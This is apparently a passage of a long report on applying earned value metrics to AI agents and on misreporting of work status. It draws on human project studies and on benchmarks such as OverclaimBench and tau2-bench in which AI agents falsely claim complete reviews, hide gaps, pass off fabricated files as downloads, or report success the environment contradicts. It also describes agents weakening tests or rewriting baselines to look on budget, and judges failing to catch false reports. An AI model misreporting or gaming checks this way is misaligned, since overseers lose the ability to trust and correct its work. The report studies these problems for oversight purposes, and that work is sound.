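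One was for the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which is designed to destroy long-range missiles in flight. Since 2007 the program had gone through three large restructures worth over $2 billion in total. The contractor had been unable to add all the changes to its baseline, the dated plan against which it measured progress. The program had not held a full review of that baseline since December 2006, although Defense Department policy called for one within six months of a major contract change. The other contract supplied targets for missile tests, and one of its orders was changed more than 20 times in about a year, either to revise the scope or to fix quality problems.

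Reviewing the plan again did not solve the problem for long. The missile agency had held seven baseline reviews for the midcourse program by the start of fiscal year 2011, but a flight test failed in December 2010. According to GAO, the failure led to another restructuring, so the program needed new reviews before anyone could assess the data again.

GAO's *Information Technology* (2009) examined 16 large federal technology projects at eight agencies that all had policies requiring earned value. On 13 of the projects, managers had not put key practices in place. Some schedules, for instance, listed important activities in the wrong order, which undermined the baseline and the earned value figures that depend on it.

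The same report shows why auditors continue to use the method. The projects' estimated lifetime costs had already grown by about $2 billion. GAO projected from trends in earned value that 11 of the projects would overrun their contracts by roughly another $1 billion, with two of them responsible for about 80% of it. These forecasts gave managers a specific warning while they could still act on it, but they do not prove that the method is accurate, because they were based on imperfect data.

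Earned value also doesn't measure quality. "Value" here means budget, so a module that passes its tests earns $50 however well it is written and whether or not anyone uses it, even if the tests missed a fault. PMI advises software teams to count a feature only when someone has accepted it, never while it is in progress. The formulas are only as reliable as the verifier, so an agent that weakened the tests would raise its own CPI.

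### Agents that change their plans

An agent may revise its plan many times a day. Some revisions will be sensible, as when it discovers that two modules must move together, but if every revision also changes the baseline, earned value no longer measures progress against a fixed plan. GAO calls this a rubber baseline, where managers keep shifting the budget to match what they have spent and so hide the overrun until it is too late to fix.

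Suppose that at the end of day 3 of the migration, the agent rewrites the plan so that each module has a budget of $70 and only 100 modules were due by then. Planned value, earned value and actual cost are now all $7,000, so CPI and SPI are both exactly 1.00. The project appears to be on budget and on schedule, though the work hasn't changed. The only sign of the rewrite is the new total budget of $14,000, which an overseer watching the indexes might miss.

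An agent can make earned value misleading without changing the total budget by moving budget from late modules to early ones. It then earns more at the start and leaves too little for the end. GAO calls such a baseline front-loaded. According to its guide, the Defense Department has found that all contracts are front-loaded to some degree because planners know more about near-term work.

Software teams have already had to reconcile earned value with changing plans. *Beyond backlogs and burndowns* (Nikravan and Forman, 2010) describes an example project in which ten developers were to build 33 features in five four-week periods. The customer could reorder and refine the features, but the team fixed the scope of each period when it began. The paper draws on earlier work that applied the 0/100 rule to testable requirements and reset the planned value each period. By the end of the fourth period,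 the team had completed 67 of 100 points, while the plan called for 76. Nikravan and Forman estimated that the team was about two weeks late. Unfinished work went back into the plan for a later period.

Government projects use a similar compromise, which GAO calls rolling wave planning. Managers plan near-term work in detail and leave later work in larger blocks, each with a budget, until it gets closer.

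Both methods could suit agents if the periods were much shorter. An overseer might fix the units, budgets and crediting rule for the next eight hours and let the agent choose how to do the work. Later work would have only rough budgets until its turn came. The agent could propose changes to this baseline, but someone else would have to approve them, as with changes to the total. The agent should not be able to edit the baseline file.

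For example, if the agent finds 20 more modules after day 3, the overseer can add $50 for each and raise the total budget to $11,000. Earned value stays at $5,000 and CPI at 0.71, so the forecast rises from $14,000 to $15,400. If the overseer also keeps the original plan, they can see that $1,400 of the forecast overrun came from extra work and the rest from the agent's low efficiency on the original modules.

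### Has anyone tried this on agents?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated CPI, SPI or earned schedule for agent runs. The closest proposals compare accepted work with the resources used. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests tracking tokens and human attention per accepted change, along with the cost of rejected changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests counting changes fit for release per dollar and per hour of human review. Neither paper tests whether its proposed measures help anyone manage an agent.

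Ratios such as cost per accepted change are closely related to CPI. The migration agent has spent $70 per accepted module against a budget of $50, so its CPI is 50 / 70, or 0.71. But cost per change does not include planned value, so it cannot show whether the agent is late. Forecasting the final cost from it also requires knowing how many changes the job needs.

The proposals do add measures that the standard indexes lack. *Beyond Code Generation* proposes recording how often an agent retries after earlier attempts have brought no real improvement in the verifier's results. A low CPI shows that too little work is getting done for the money spent, and a high retry rate suggests that repeated failed attempts may be the reason. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* also proposes tracking the queue of changes waiting for a decision. Under the 0/100 rule, 30 finished modules waiting for a human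 reviewer earn no value, so a slow reviewer can lower SPI even when the agent is working on schedule.

Setting the budget may be the hardest part of applying earned value to agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that some runs of a coding task used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Every model also underestimated its own token use when asked to predict it before starting. An agent therefore should not set its own budget. A low CPI on a single task may reflect chance variation between runs or a bad estimate as much as bad work.

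Variation in the cost of individual units matters less in a job with many units. If the cost of each module varied independently, with a standard deviation as large as its average, the total for 200 modules would have a standard deviation of only about 7% of its average, because the chance differences largely cancel. Real totals will vary more, since a problem in a shared component can raise the cost of many modules at once. A systematic underestimate makes the budget too low, but the forecast corrects for it if it affects all modules equally.

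Earned value is least useful for a task that cannot be divided, such as finding a single fault. Under the 0/100 rule, earned value and CPI stay at zero until the agent succeeds, so the forecast, which divides by CPI, cannot be calculated. Weighted milestones help only if someone can name them before knowing where the fault is.

Cost per unit may also change during a run. *TokenCast* (2026) points out that each call to a model includes the context left by earlier steps, so the same kind of action can cost more late in a session than early. During a run, it forecasts how many more tokens the agent will use, which makes it the nearest existing counterpart to an estimate at completion. However, an agent can use exactly the predicted number of tokens without completing the job.

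*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a cost model that adds human oversight and infrastructure to the cost of tokens, with separate factors for growing context and rejected work. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects, but its wider definition of cost matters for any version of CPI. The budget and the spending must cover the same kinds of cost, and if the $7,000 covers only tokens, an agent that needs constant human correction will look cheaper than it is.

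GAO's *Contract Performance Reports* cites studies in which performance indicators could predict a program's final outcome once it was 15% complete, which in the migration would be after 30 modules. This result is promising but untested for agents. The studies concern programs run by people, and an agent may choose the 30 easiest modules first, exhaust its context or break shared code later. Researchers could test whether the result holds for agents at little expense by rerunning the verifier at intervals during many long runs and comparing each early forecast with the final cost.

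## Why people misreport the status of their own projects

Earned value is only as accurate as the count of finished work it is based on. On projects run by people, those doing the work usually supply that count, and it is often too high, with some of the excess due to honest mistakes. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* separates error, a manager's failure to see the true status, from bias, the tendency to report a better status than the one the manager sees. Suppose a project is 60% complete, but its manager believes it is 70% complete and reports 80%. Half of the 20-point gap is error and half is bias. Better measurement would remove the error, but the manager could still overstate the project's status.

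### The 90% syndrome

Armour writes in *How We Build Things*, a column for Communications of the ACM, that programmers and testers normally reply "about 90%" when a project manager asks how complete a task is. Researchers call this pattern the 90% syndrome. Baker (1992), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Software Size Increase*, quotes an early description in which estimates of the completed share rise as planned until they reach 80% or 90%, then increase slowly until the task is finished. A project can therefore be reported as nearly done for much of its life.

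Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe a leading semiconductor firm that planned to develop a chip in 34 weeks and allowed no time for rework. At the original deadline, the project seemed to be 79% complete. But tests of the prototype revealed major problems, tests of a second prototype revealed more, and the team finished in week 81. A senior manager at one company told them that its products took 225% of the projected time on average.

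People can misreport their projects' status without lying. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, built a computer simulation of software development and applied it to a NASA project. In the simulation, the syndrome came from the combination of underestimating the work and measuring progress imprecisely because of poor visibility.

Suppose a team budgets 1,000 working days for a job that will take 1,600. It has no good way to measure finished work, so it reports progress as the share of the budget it has used. As the budget runs out, the team sees that much work remains and raises its reported figure more slowly.

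| Working days used | Reported complete | Really complete |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 31% |
| 900 | 90% | 56% |
| 1,250 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 100% |

The reported figure is 90% or higher for the last 700 days, which is 44% of the job's duration. If the budget had been correct, the share spent would have matched the share of work completed. If the team had been able to measure finished work, it would have learned at day 500 that it was far behind, and could have revised the budget then.

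Both conditions are common. Buehler and colleagues (1994) describe the planning fallacy, in which people accept that their predictions are usually unrealistic but still make an optimistic one for their current task. On visibility, *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model* (Neimeier, 1994) cites a book by Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, which says that nobody generally knows a software project's real progress until it is about 80% complete. The team doesn't test the parts together until then, so it doesn't know how many errors they contain.

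Ford and Sterman built a simulation to show that the syndrome can occur even when a project has plenty of staff and money. In their model, a team completes a piece of work, checks it and releases it to the next stage. The checks miss some errors, which a later stage may discover. The work then no longer counts as finished until both teams agree on a repair and someone carries it out. The chip project's 79% would have included work with such errors, which looked finished only because nobody had tested the prototype.

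Their interviews suggest that hurrying makes this worse. When stages overlapped and deadlines were tight, engineers built on parts that were still changing and spent less time checking them. One engineer's team had put off its analysis of possible failures until the second prototype. "We just don't have time to do it," he said.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better visibility helps. Baker, whose thesis Abdel-Hamid supervised, had graduate students manage a simulated software project based on NASA data. They set the staffing level and cost estimate after each 40-day status report. One group saw the project grow gradually to 610 tasks, while the other learned of the whole increase at once, after day 80. Baker concluded that greater visibility significantly improved the schedule. But the experiment tested the effect of learning earlier how much work there was, so it is only indirect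 evidence about the effect of measuring how much work is finished.

### How often managers slant their reports

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) estimated, from a sample of 56 experienced project managers, that 60% of status reports were biased, and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of 100 reports, more than 40 would make the project look better than the manager thought it was, fewer than 20 would make it look worse, and 40 would be unbiased. An unbiased report could still be wrong, because the manager might have misjudged the project.

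The 60% figure is a fairly loose estimate. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) explains that it applies to high-risk projects and came from a simulation model that relied on the opinions of the 56 managers and a few risk experts. The paper also says that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

In 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith published a larger survey of 561 project managers on when managers slant their reports to executives. Optimistic bias was associated with lower-quality reports, and projects with better reports performed better. The researchers reported that the executive's power, the quality of the executive's communication and the manager's trust in the executive directly influenced selective reporting. A survey like this cannot easily establish cause, because a failing project also gives its manager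 more to hide.

Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and AMRIS, a sister company of American Airlines, formed a joint venture to build CONFIRM, an advanced reservation system. The project failed at a cost of $125 million. Senior managers claimed to be surprised to discover the project's true state, and blamed employees for not disclosing it in time.

Keil and colleagues argue that the partners could have stopped or redirected CONFIRM earlier and saved millions if the executives had known its status "and been willing to deal with it." The second condition is important because the claim that the executives were surprised comes from the executives themselves, and blaming the staff was convenient for them. The case is therefore better evidence that reporting broke down than of who was at fault.

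### Five findings from 14 studies

The same researchers summarized 15 years of their work for executives in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014). They drew five findings from 14 studies, which included interviews, surveys and laboratory experiments.

They found that executives cannot rely on staff to report problems. People were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was still time to fix it. The second reason can be innocent, but the delay leaves less time to act. In *Yes Men*, Keil gives the example of Providian Trust, whose chief executive had approved a $22 million computer upgrade. Employees assured him that it was going well, and the company ended up spending $36 million to fix it.

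People misreport for several reasons besides dishonesty. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those who took more risks or had higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport. So were people in workplaces that tolerated self-interest, compared with workplaces that followed rules strictly. Culture also had an effect. Americans became more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside supplier, but South Koreans did not. Pessimists gave the most accurate reports, apparently because their pessimism offset their errors in judging the project.

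Putting a senior executive in charge can make reports less accurate. Managers tended to misreport more when the person receiving the report had more power over their careers. One interviewee said it would probably be "career suicide" to give bad news about an executive's favorite project.

Executives also ignore bad news when they get it. Before the US government launched its health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, in October 2013, a consulting firm warned of many of the problems that followed. Some senior White House officials were reportedly briefed on the warning that April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. In interviews, professional auditors said that executives had played down or ignored their reports too.

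Aggressive auditing cannot make up for staff withholding information, and may lead them to withhold more. This finding comes largely from *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*.

### How audits can make reporting worse

Keil and colleagues studied nine technology projects in one US state, where an oversight board could block a project's funding by refusing to certify it. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people, including project staff, users, contractors and the auditors who reviewed monthly reports for the board. When the researchers chose the projects, the board rated eight of them "green", meaning routine, and the other "yellow". The researchers found some misreporting on eight of the nine projects.

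Many project staff thought the auditors treated them unfairly and gave them nothing useful in return, so they put less effort into reports and hid problems. When auditors noticed, they concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive, and asked more questions. The staff took the questions as further proof of unfairness and disclosed even less. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust, and they saw the whole cycle on five projects.

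The largest project was a public safety system that had already cost more than $25 million. One of its managers went to a meeting determined to answer only what the auditors asked. When they asked whether he had a schedule for which counties would get the system next, he said no, because the order was settled but the dates were not. The state's chief technology officer then contacted the agency, and its head heard that the team had no schedule at all. A board member complained that the team had spent years promising every solution in "one more month". The board eventually withdrew the project's certification and approved only a planning process.

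Staff described several ways of hiding bad news without stating anything plainly false:

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Selective highlighting | A report included training details that made the deadline impossible, but did not list this as a risk |
| Reclassifying work | Managers reported a project as complete with about $150,000 of work left, which they moved into later phases too small for the board to review |
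| Redefining deliverables | Releases came out on time but did much less than the plan had promised |
| Selecting numbers | Reports showed contractors at the budgeted $60 an hour, whatever they really cost |
| Avoiding the label "project" | Agencies split their work into pieces that fell below the board's size limit |

Some of these tactics would also corrupt earned value. A release with half its functions missing would still earn its full budget if the auditor checked only that something had been delivered. Reporting contractors' pay at the budgeted rate would leave any raise out of actual cost, and therefore out of the cost performance index.

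The auditors knew they were missing things. Two of them rated their confidence in the monthly reports from all 33 projects that submitted them, and gave no report more than 90%. But they were reluctant to call anyone a liar. One said that people think they can overcome a problem, so they decide to report it next month.

The study shows how audits can backfire, but not that they do so on average. The researchers had no comparison group of similar projects without audits, and troubled projects may attract both more scrutiny and more evasion. The cases also show no consistent pattern. On one project, the team had paid out half its supplier budget for 10% of the promised functions and reported the delays without explaining them. The auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, the reports changed, and the auditors eventually relaxed. On the project with the hidden $150,000 of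 work, the auditors had asked few questions and never found out about it.

Keil and colleagues recommend making audits fair, open and useful to the project, rather than reducing them. The one team that did not misreport had spent time with the auditors agreeing on what its reports should contain. The researchers also suggest regular meetings about what has gone well, moving staff between projects and auditing, and rewarding auditors when projects succeed, though they warn that an auditor who gets too close to a team may let serious misreporting pass. To break an established cycle, they recommend that each side reveal its methods to the other. They expect this to reduce evasion but have not tested it. But the auditors had a list of over 100 checks and asked the researchers to keep it from project staff, who might otherwise tailor their reports to it.

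In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil and colleagues also advise executives to compare a status report with the views of other people close to the project, at different levels of the organization.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their findings to agents is an argument by analogy. The analogy is stronger for some causes of misreporting than for others.

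Agents, like people, underestimate the work ahead, as the low token forecasts in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* suggest. They also have poor visibility into progress, since an agent may know about its subagents' work, and its own earlier work, only from short messages and notes. If Abdel-Hamid's explanation is right, these two conditions could keep an agent reporting that it is 90% done for hours, whatever its motives.

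Visibility should be much easier to improve for agents, though. The chip designers had to make a prototype before they could discover what was wrong with their design. In the migration of 200 modules, an overseer can rerun the tests every few hours for little more than the cost of computing time. An underestimate of the work would then show up early, because far fewer modules would be passing than planned.

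Hidden rework is also likely, especially when subagents work in parallel. Suppose ten subagents migrate modules that depend on a login component while another is still changing it. They are in much the same position as Ford and Sterman's engineers, and all ten may report success before anyone runs the modules together.

Training may lead agents to misreport their progress, much as fear for their careers leads people to. If training rewarded a model for saying that a task was complete, without checking whether it was, the model could learn to say so without anything like fear. That makes error and bias harder to separate, because nobody can ask what the agent really believed. The transcript can help by showing that the agent had the correct information, for example when a test failed and the agent then reported that it had passed.

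The cycle of distrust is a weaker analogy for agents because it depends on people remembering and resenting how auditors treated them, whereas many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Frequent checks made the state's project staff evasive, but they are less likely to have that effect on agents. The auditors' reason for hiding their checklist may still apply, since an agent that knows exactly what a check covers could pass it without doing the work, particularly if its training rewarded passing such checks. The advice to reveal every method of inspection might therefore suit human teams but not agents.

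The finding about ignored warnings applies most directly to AI agents, because it concerns whoever receives the report. When GPT-5.4 gave up early in SentinelBench, it accurately reported that it had found nothing, but a harness that registered only the submission would have ignored that message.

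## False claims that a task is complete

Several research teams have compared agents' reports with what the agents really did, so the evidence that agents misreport their work no longer depends on an analogy with people. The teams measured different things, though. Suppose the agent in the database job ends its run with a final message to the company. That message could mislead the company in four ways:

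| Problem | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | The agent claims to have compared all 200 reports with their old versions, but it compared only 184 | The transcript |
| False success | The agent claims that all 200 reports work, but 13 fail | The environment state |
| Undisclosed gap | The agent describes its comparisons without mentioning the 16 reports it skipped | The transcript |
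| Lie | The agent knows that it skipped 16 reports and intends the company to believe otherwise | The agent's intent, which nobody can observe directly |

False success, also called false completion, and overclaiming can occur separately. If the agent compared all 200 reports and later broke 13 of them, its account of the comparisons is accurate, but its claim that all the reports work is a false success. If it skipped 16 reports that happen to work but says it compared all 200, it has overclaimed even though the job is complete. Most of the studies don't consider whether the agent intended to mislead, because an overseer who acts on a misleading account suffers the same harm either way.

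### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents finish long but feasible reviews, and whether they admit it when they don't. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In each, an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief:

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
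| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next period of work | 519 | 3 |

The researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to hide anything. They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line programs and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Every collection fit in each proprietary model's context window. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

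A program searched each transcript for the files' contents. It counted a file as touched if a tool call by the main agent or a subagent returned at least one line unique to that file. When a run missed any file, an LLM judge compared the list of missed files with the agent's final message and brief to decide whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

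Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), they misled the reader about it. They falsely claimed complete coverage in 409 and did not disclose the gap in 213.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
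| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 modules in the payments service and claimed to have read all of them, "not a sample". One of the 46 modules it hadn't opened contained a defect, which Opus 5 failed to report.

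The undisclosed gaps are harder to notice. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules. This was true, but a reader could easily assume that it had read them all, when it had opened only 136. Opus 5, by contrast, honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had left unread.

The planted defects show what these gaps could cost. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to find it had appeared in its tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The researchers checked every run for every defect in its task:

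| What the agent did | Checks | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left the gap out | 650 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so a candid report is a sign that defects may remain, not that the review was thorough. Part of the difference between the rows comes from the mix of tasks, because agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where defects were also harder to spot.

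### Subagents improved the work more than the reports

In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues gave the Claude and GPT-5.6 models the same five tasks and either required or prohibited subagents.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
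| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews more thorough, so misleading reports were rarer overall. When a review was still incomplete, however, the main agent was less likely to admit it. Agents admitted the gap in 19% of incomplete runs without subagents (66 of 342) and in only 6% with them (12 of 195). The Claude models account for the higher rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs, because the GPT-5.6 models already misled readers in over 90% of theirs. The main agents may not have known what their subagents skipped, but the experiment did not test this.

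### The limits of OverclaimBench

The main limitation is that the researchers designed the tasks to bring out overclaiming. They used large collections, nested folders and defects spread across several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce it. The figures of 67.9% and 80.4% therefore describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. There are also only five tasks, and repeating each one 20 times shows how much an agent's results vary on that task, but not how it would do on others.

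The judge's verdicts were consistent, though this does not show that they were correct. When it assessed each incomplete run eight more times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs.

The definition of a complete review was generous, since an agent got credit for a file after reading one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines, so more runs would have counted as incomplete under a stricter definition. An agent might have a good reason to search for likely problems instead of reading everything, but that wouldn't justify claiming to have read every file.

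### What a report without an admission is worth

Imagine an overseer who receives one of these briefs and finds no mention of a gap. The overseer wants to know how likely it is that the agent touched every file. Before reading the brief, the best estimate is the share of all runs that were complete, which is 366 out of 1,140, or 32%. The brief is useful evidence only if complete and incomplete runs tend to produce different briefs. The likelihood ratio measures this difference:

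LR = P(no admitted gap | complete) / P(no admitted gap | incomplete)

The judge assessed only the incomplete runs, so the numerator has to be assumed. It is 1 if agents never report a gap after a complete review. The denominator is 622/774, or 0.804, which makes the ratio 1/0.804, or about 1.24, under that assumption.

To update the estimate, the overseer multiplies the odds that the run was complete by the likelihood ratio:

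366/774 × 1.24 ≈ 0.59

Odds of 0.59 to 1 are a probability of 37%. Counting the briefs gives the same answer, because 366 of the 988 that admit no gap come from complete runs. Reading the brief has raised the overseer's estimate by only five percentage points, even under the most favorable assumption possible, that agents never report gaps after complete reviews. If they sometimes did, the fraction's numerator would be smaller and the brief would raise the estimate by even less.

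A ratio so close to 1 changes an overseer's confidence only slightly, whatever it was initially. Confidence that the work was complete would rise from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to 92%.

An explicit claim to have read everything is only slightly better evidence. There were 409 false claims of this kind. Even if every complete run had also ended with one, only 366 of the 775 claims, or 47%, would have been true. An admission of gaps is much stronger evidence. If agents never admit gaps after complete reviews, an admission proves that the review was incomplete. The overseer should therefore believe an admission much more readily than a claim to have read everything.

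The value of a report also depends on the model. When a report from Opus 5 contains no admission, the chance that the review is complete rises from 39% to 52%. For GPT-5.6-luna, it rises from 22% to 23%. In the experiment that required subagents, 67.5% of the runs with subagents were complete, compared with 43% of those without. But the likelihood ratio fell from 1.24 to 1.07, so a report without an admission added almost nothing to what the overseer could have guessed.

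Overseers should not apply these percentages directly to other work. To know how far to trust an agent's report on a particular kind of task, they need to check some past runs of that kind and count how often the agents finished and, when they didn't, how often they hid it.

### Claims that the environment contradicts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success using tasks in which a program can check the final state of a database. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either.

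The study covered 9,876 conversations by models from eight families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases that claimed success or admitted failure. This method classified 616 as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. When people labeled 200 of the clear cases, they agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

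False successes made up nearly half the failures in the airline and retail conversations, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them in time. But only the telecom tasks had this feature, and they also differed from the airline and retail tasks in other ways.

The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model was trained to reason at length before answering, but it used much of that reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

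Claims of success were more likely to be true here than in OverclaimBench. If every successful conversation ended with a clear claim of success, about 93% of all such claims were true. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.8, but the percentage is high mainly because the agents succeeded in 82% of conversations.

Advani found a similar problem in AppWorld, where agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure excludes runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything, as well as two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished.

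### Why LLM judges believed the agents

A common way to catch false successes is to have another model read the transcript. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, with several prompts, and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best result was 0.64, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not improve on that result.

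The judges relied too heavily on confident language. Advani compared their ratings of failed tasks, some of which the agents had falsely told customers were complete. On a scale from 0 to 1 for completion, messages that claimed success scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than messages that admitted failure.

Removing the closing message raised the score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only from 0.58 to 0.64. In AppWorld, the judges saw a list of the agent's actions but no closing message. They treated longer and more complex lists as signs of success, and the best score was 0.54. One prompt stated that an agent cannot have completed a task that requires changes if it has only read data, but the judges still struggled to apply this rule.

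A simple program that learned from word patterns in labeled examples did much better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The program also needs examples from the same kind of work. Its score fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

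More recent judges can do better when the evidence is in the transcript. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, and gave it the records of the agents' work. It caught 60% of these claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when given a procedure for checking each claim against the records. With the procedure, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Deciding whether a database changed is harder, since a judge without access to the database may have no way to find out.

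### Tasks that cannot be completed

The agents in OverclaimBench could have done all the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether agents would report an obstacle that made success impossible. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks involving files that the agent could not read, download or use to answer the question.

| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average rate |
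|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the necessary information | That the information was missing | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is in the same folder | That it had used the other file | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | That the download had failed | 72.1% |
| The file does not exist online | That the download had failed | 60.7% |

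In the last two situations, agents sometimes wrote a fake version of the file and passed it off as the download. They did this in 22% of runs when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the file did not exist. An agent that gave any hint that its file was synthetic counted as honest.

Guo and colleagues call this upward deception, after the way employees conceal bad news from their superiors. Under their definition, a final report counts as upward deception if it makes the task look more successful than the run shows it to be, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

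Ordinary formatting instructions made concealment more common. Many of the reading tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate of concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced the rate, from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. An overseer should therefore include both this instruction and a field for problems in any reporting template, but cannot rely on either. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks show how agents respond to obstacles but don't measure how often agents will meet them.

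### False reports in real coding sessions

Real sessions give a better idea of how often misreporting happens in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.6% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as claiming that an upload or a test had succeeded when it had not.

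This does not mean that agents misreported their work in 22.6% of sessions, since one session can contain many episodes and another none. The method also misses any false claim that the developer overlooked or fixed without comment. It is least suited to long unsupervised runs, because no developer is present to object.

Tang and colleagues found that episodes of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the proportion involving inaccurate self-reports grew. When they analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Part of the overall increase may come from developers switching to command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of episodes.

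Yang and colleagues randomly selected reports from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, and checked each claim against the agent's records instead of relying on complaints. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support. This count includes minor errors as well as serious ones.

Transluce, a research organization, used a much stricter standard in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Its judge looked for cases in which an agent had accurate information but its messages would give a reasonable user too favorable a picture of the work. It rated a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production, and found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

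The 37% figure is the share of reports with any unfaithful claim, and the 1.8% figure is the share of sessions with a severe one, so the two do not conflict. The higher figure is probably more relevant to someone overseeing a long run, because a small error in an early report can affect everything the agent builds on it. All three studies draw on SWE-chat, so their findings are not independent.

Correcting a false report also takes time. Yang and colleagues found that when a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong, dealing with the problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of agent time. At least 10% of cases took more than half an hour.

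### Proposed causes

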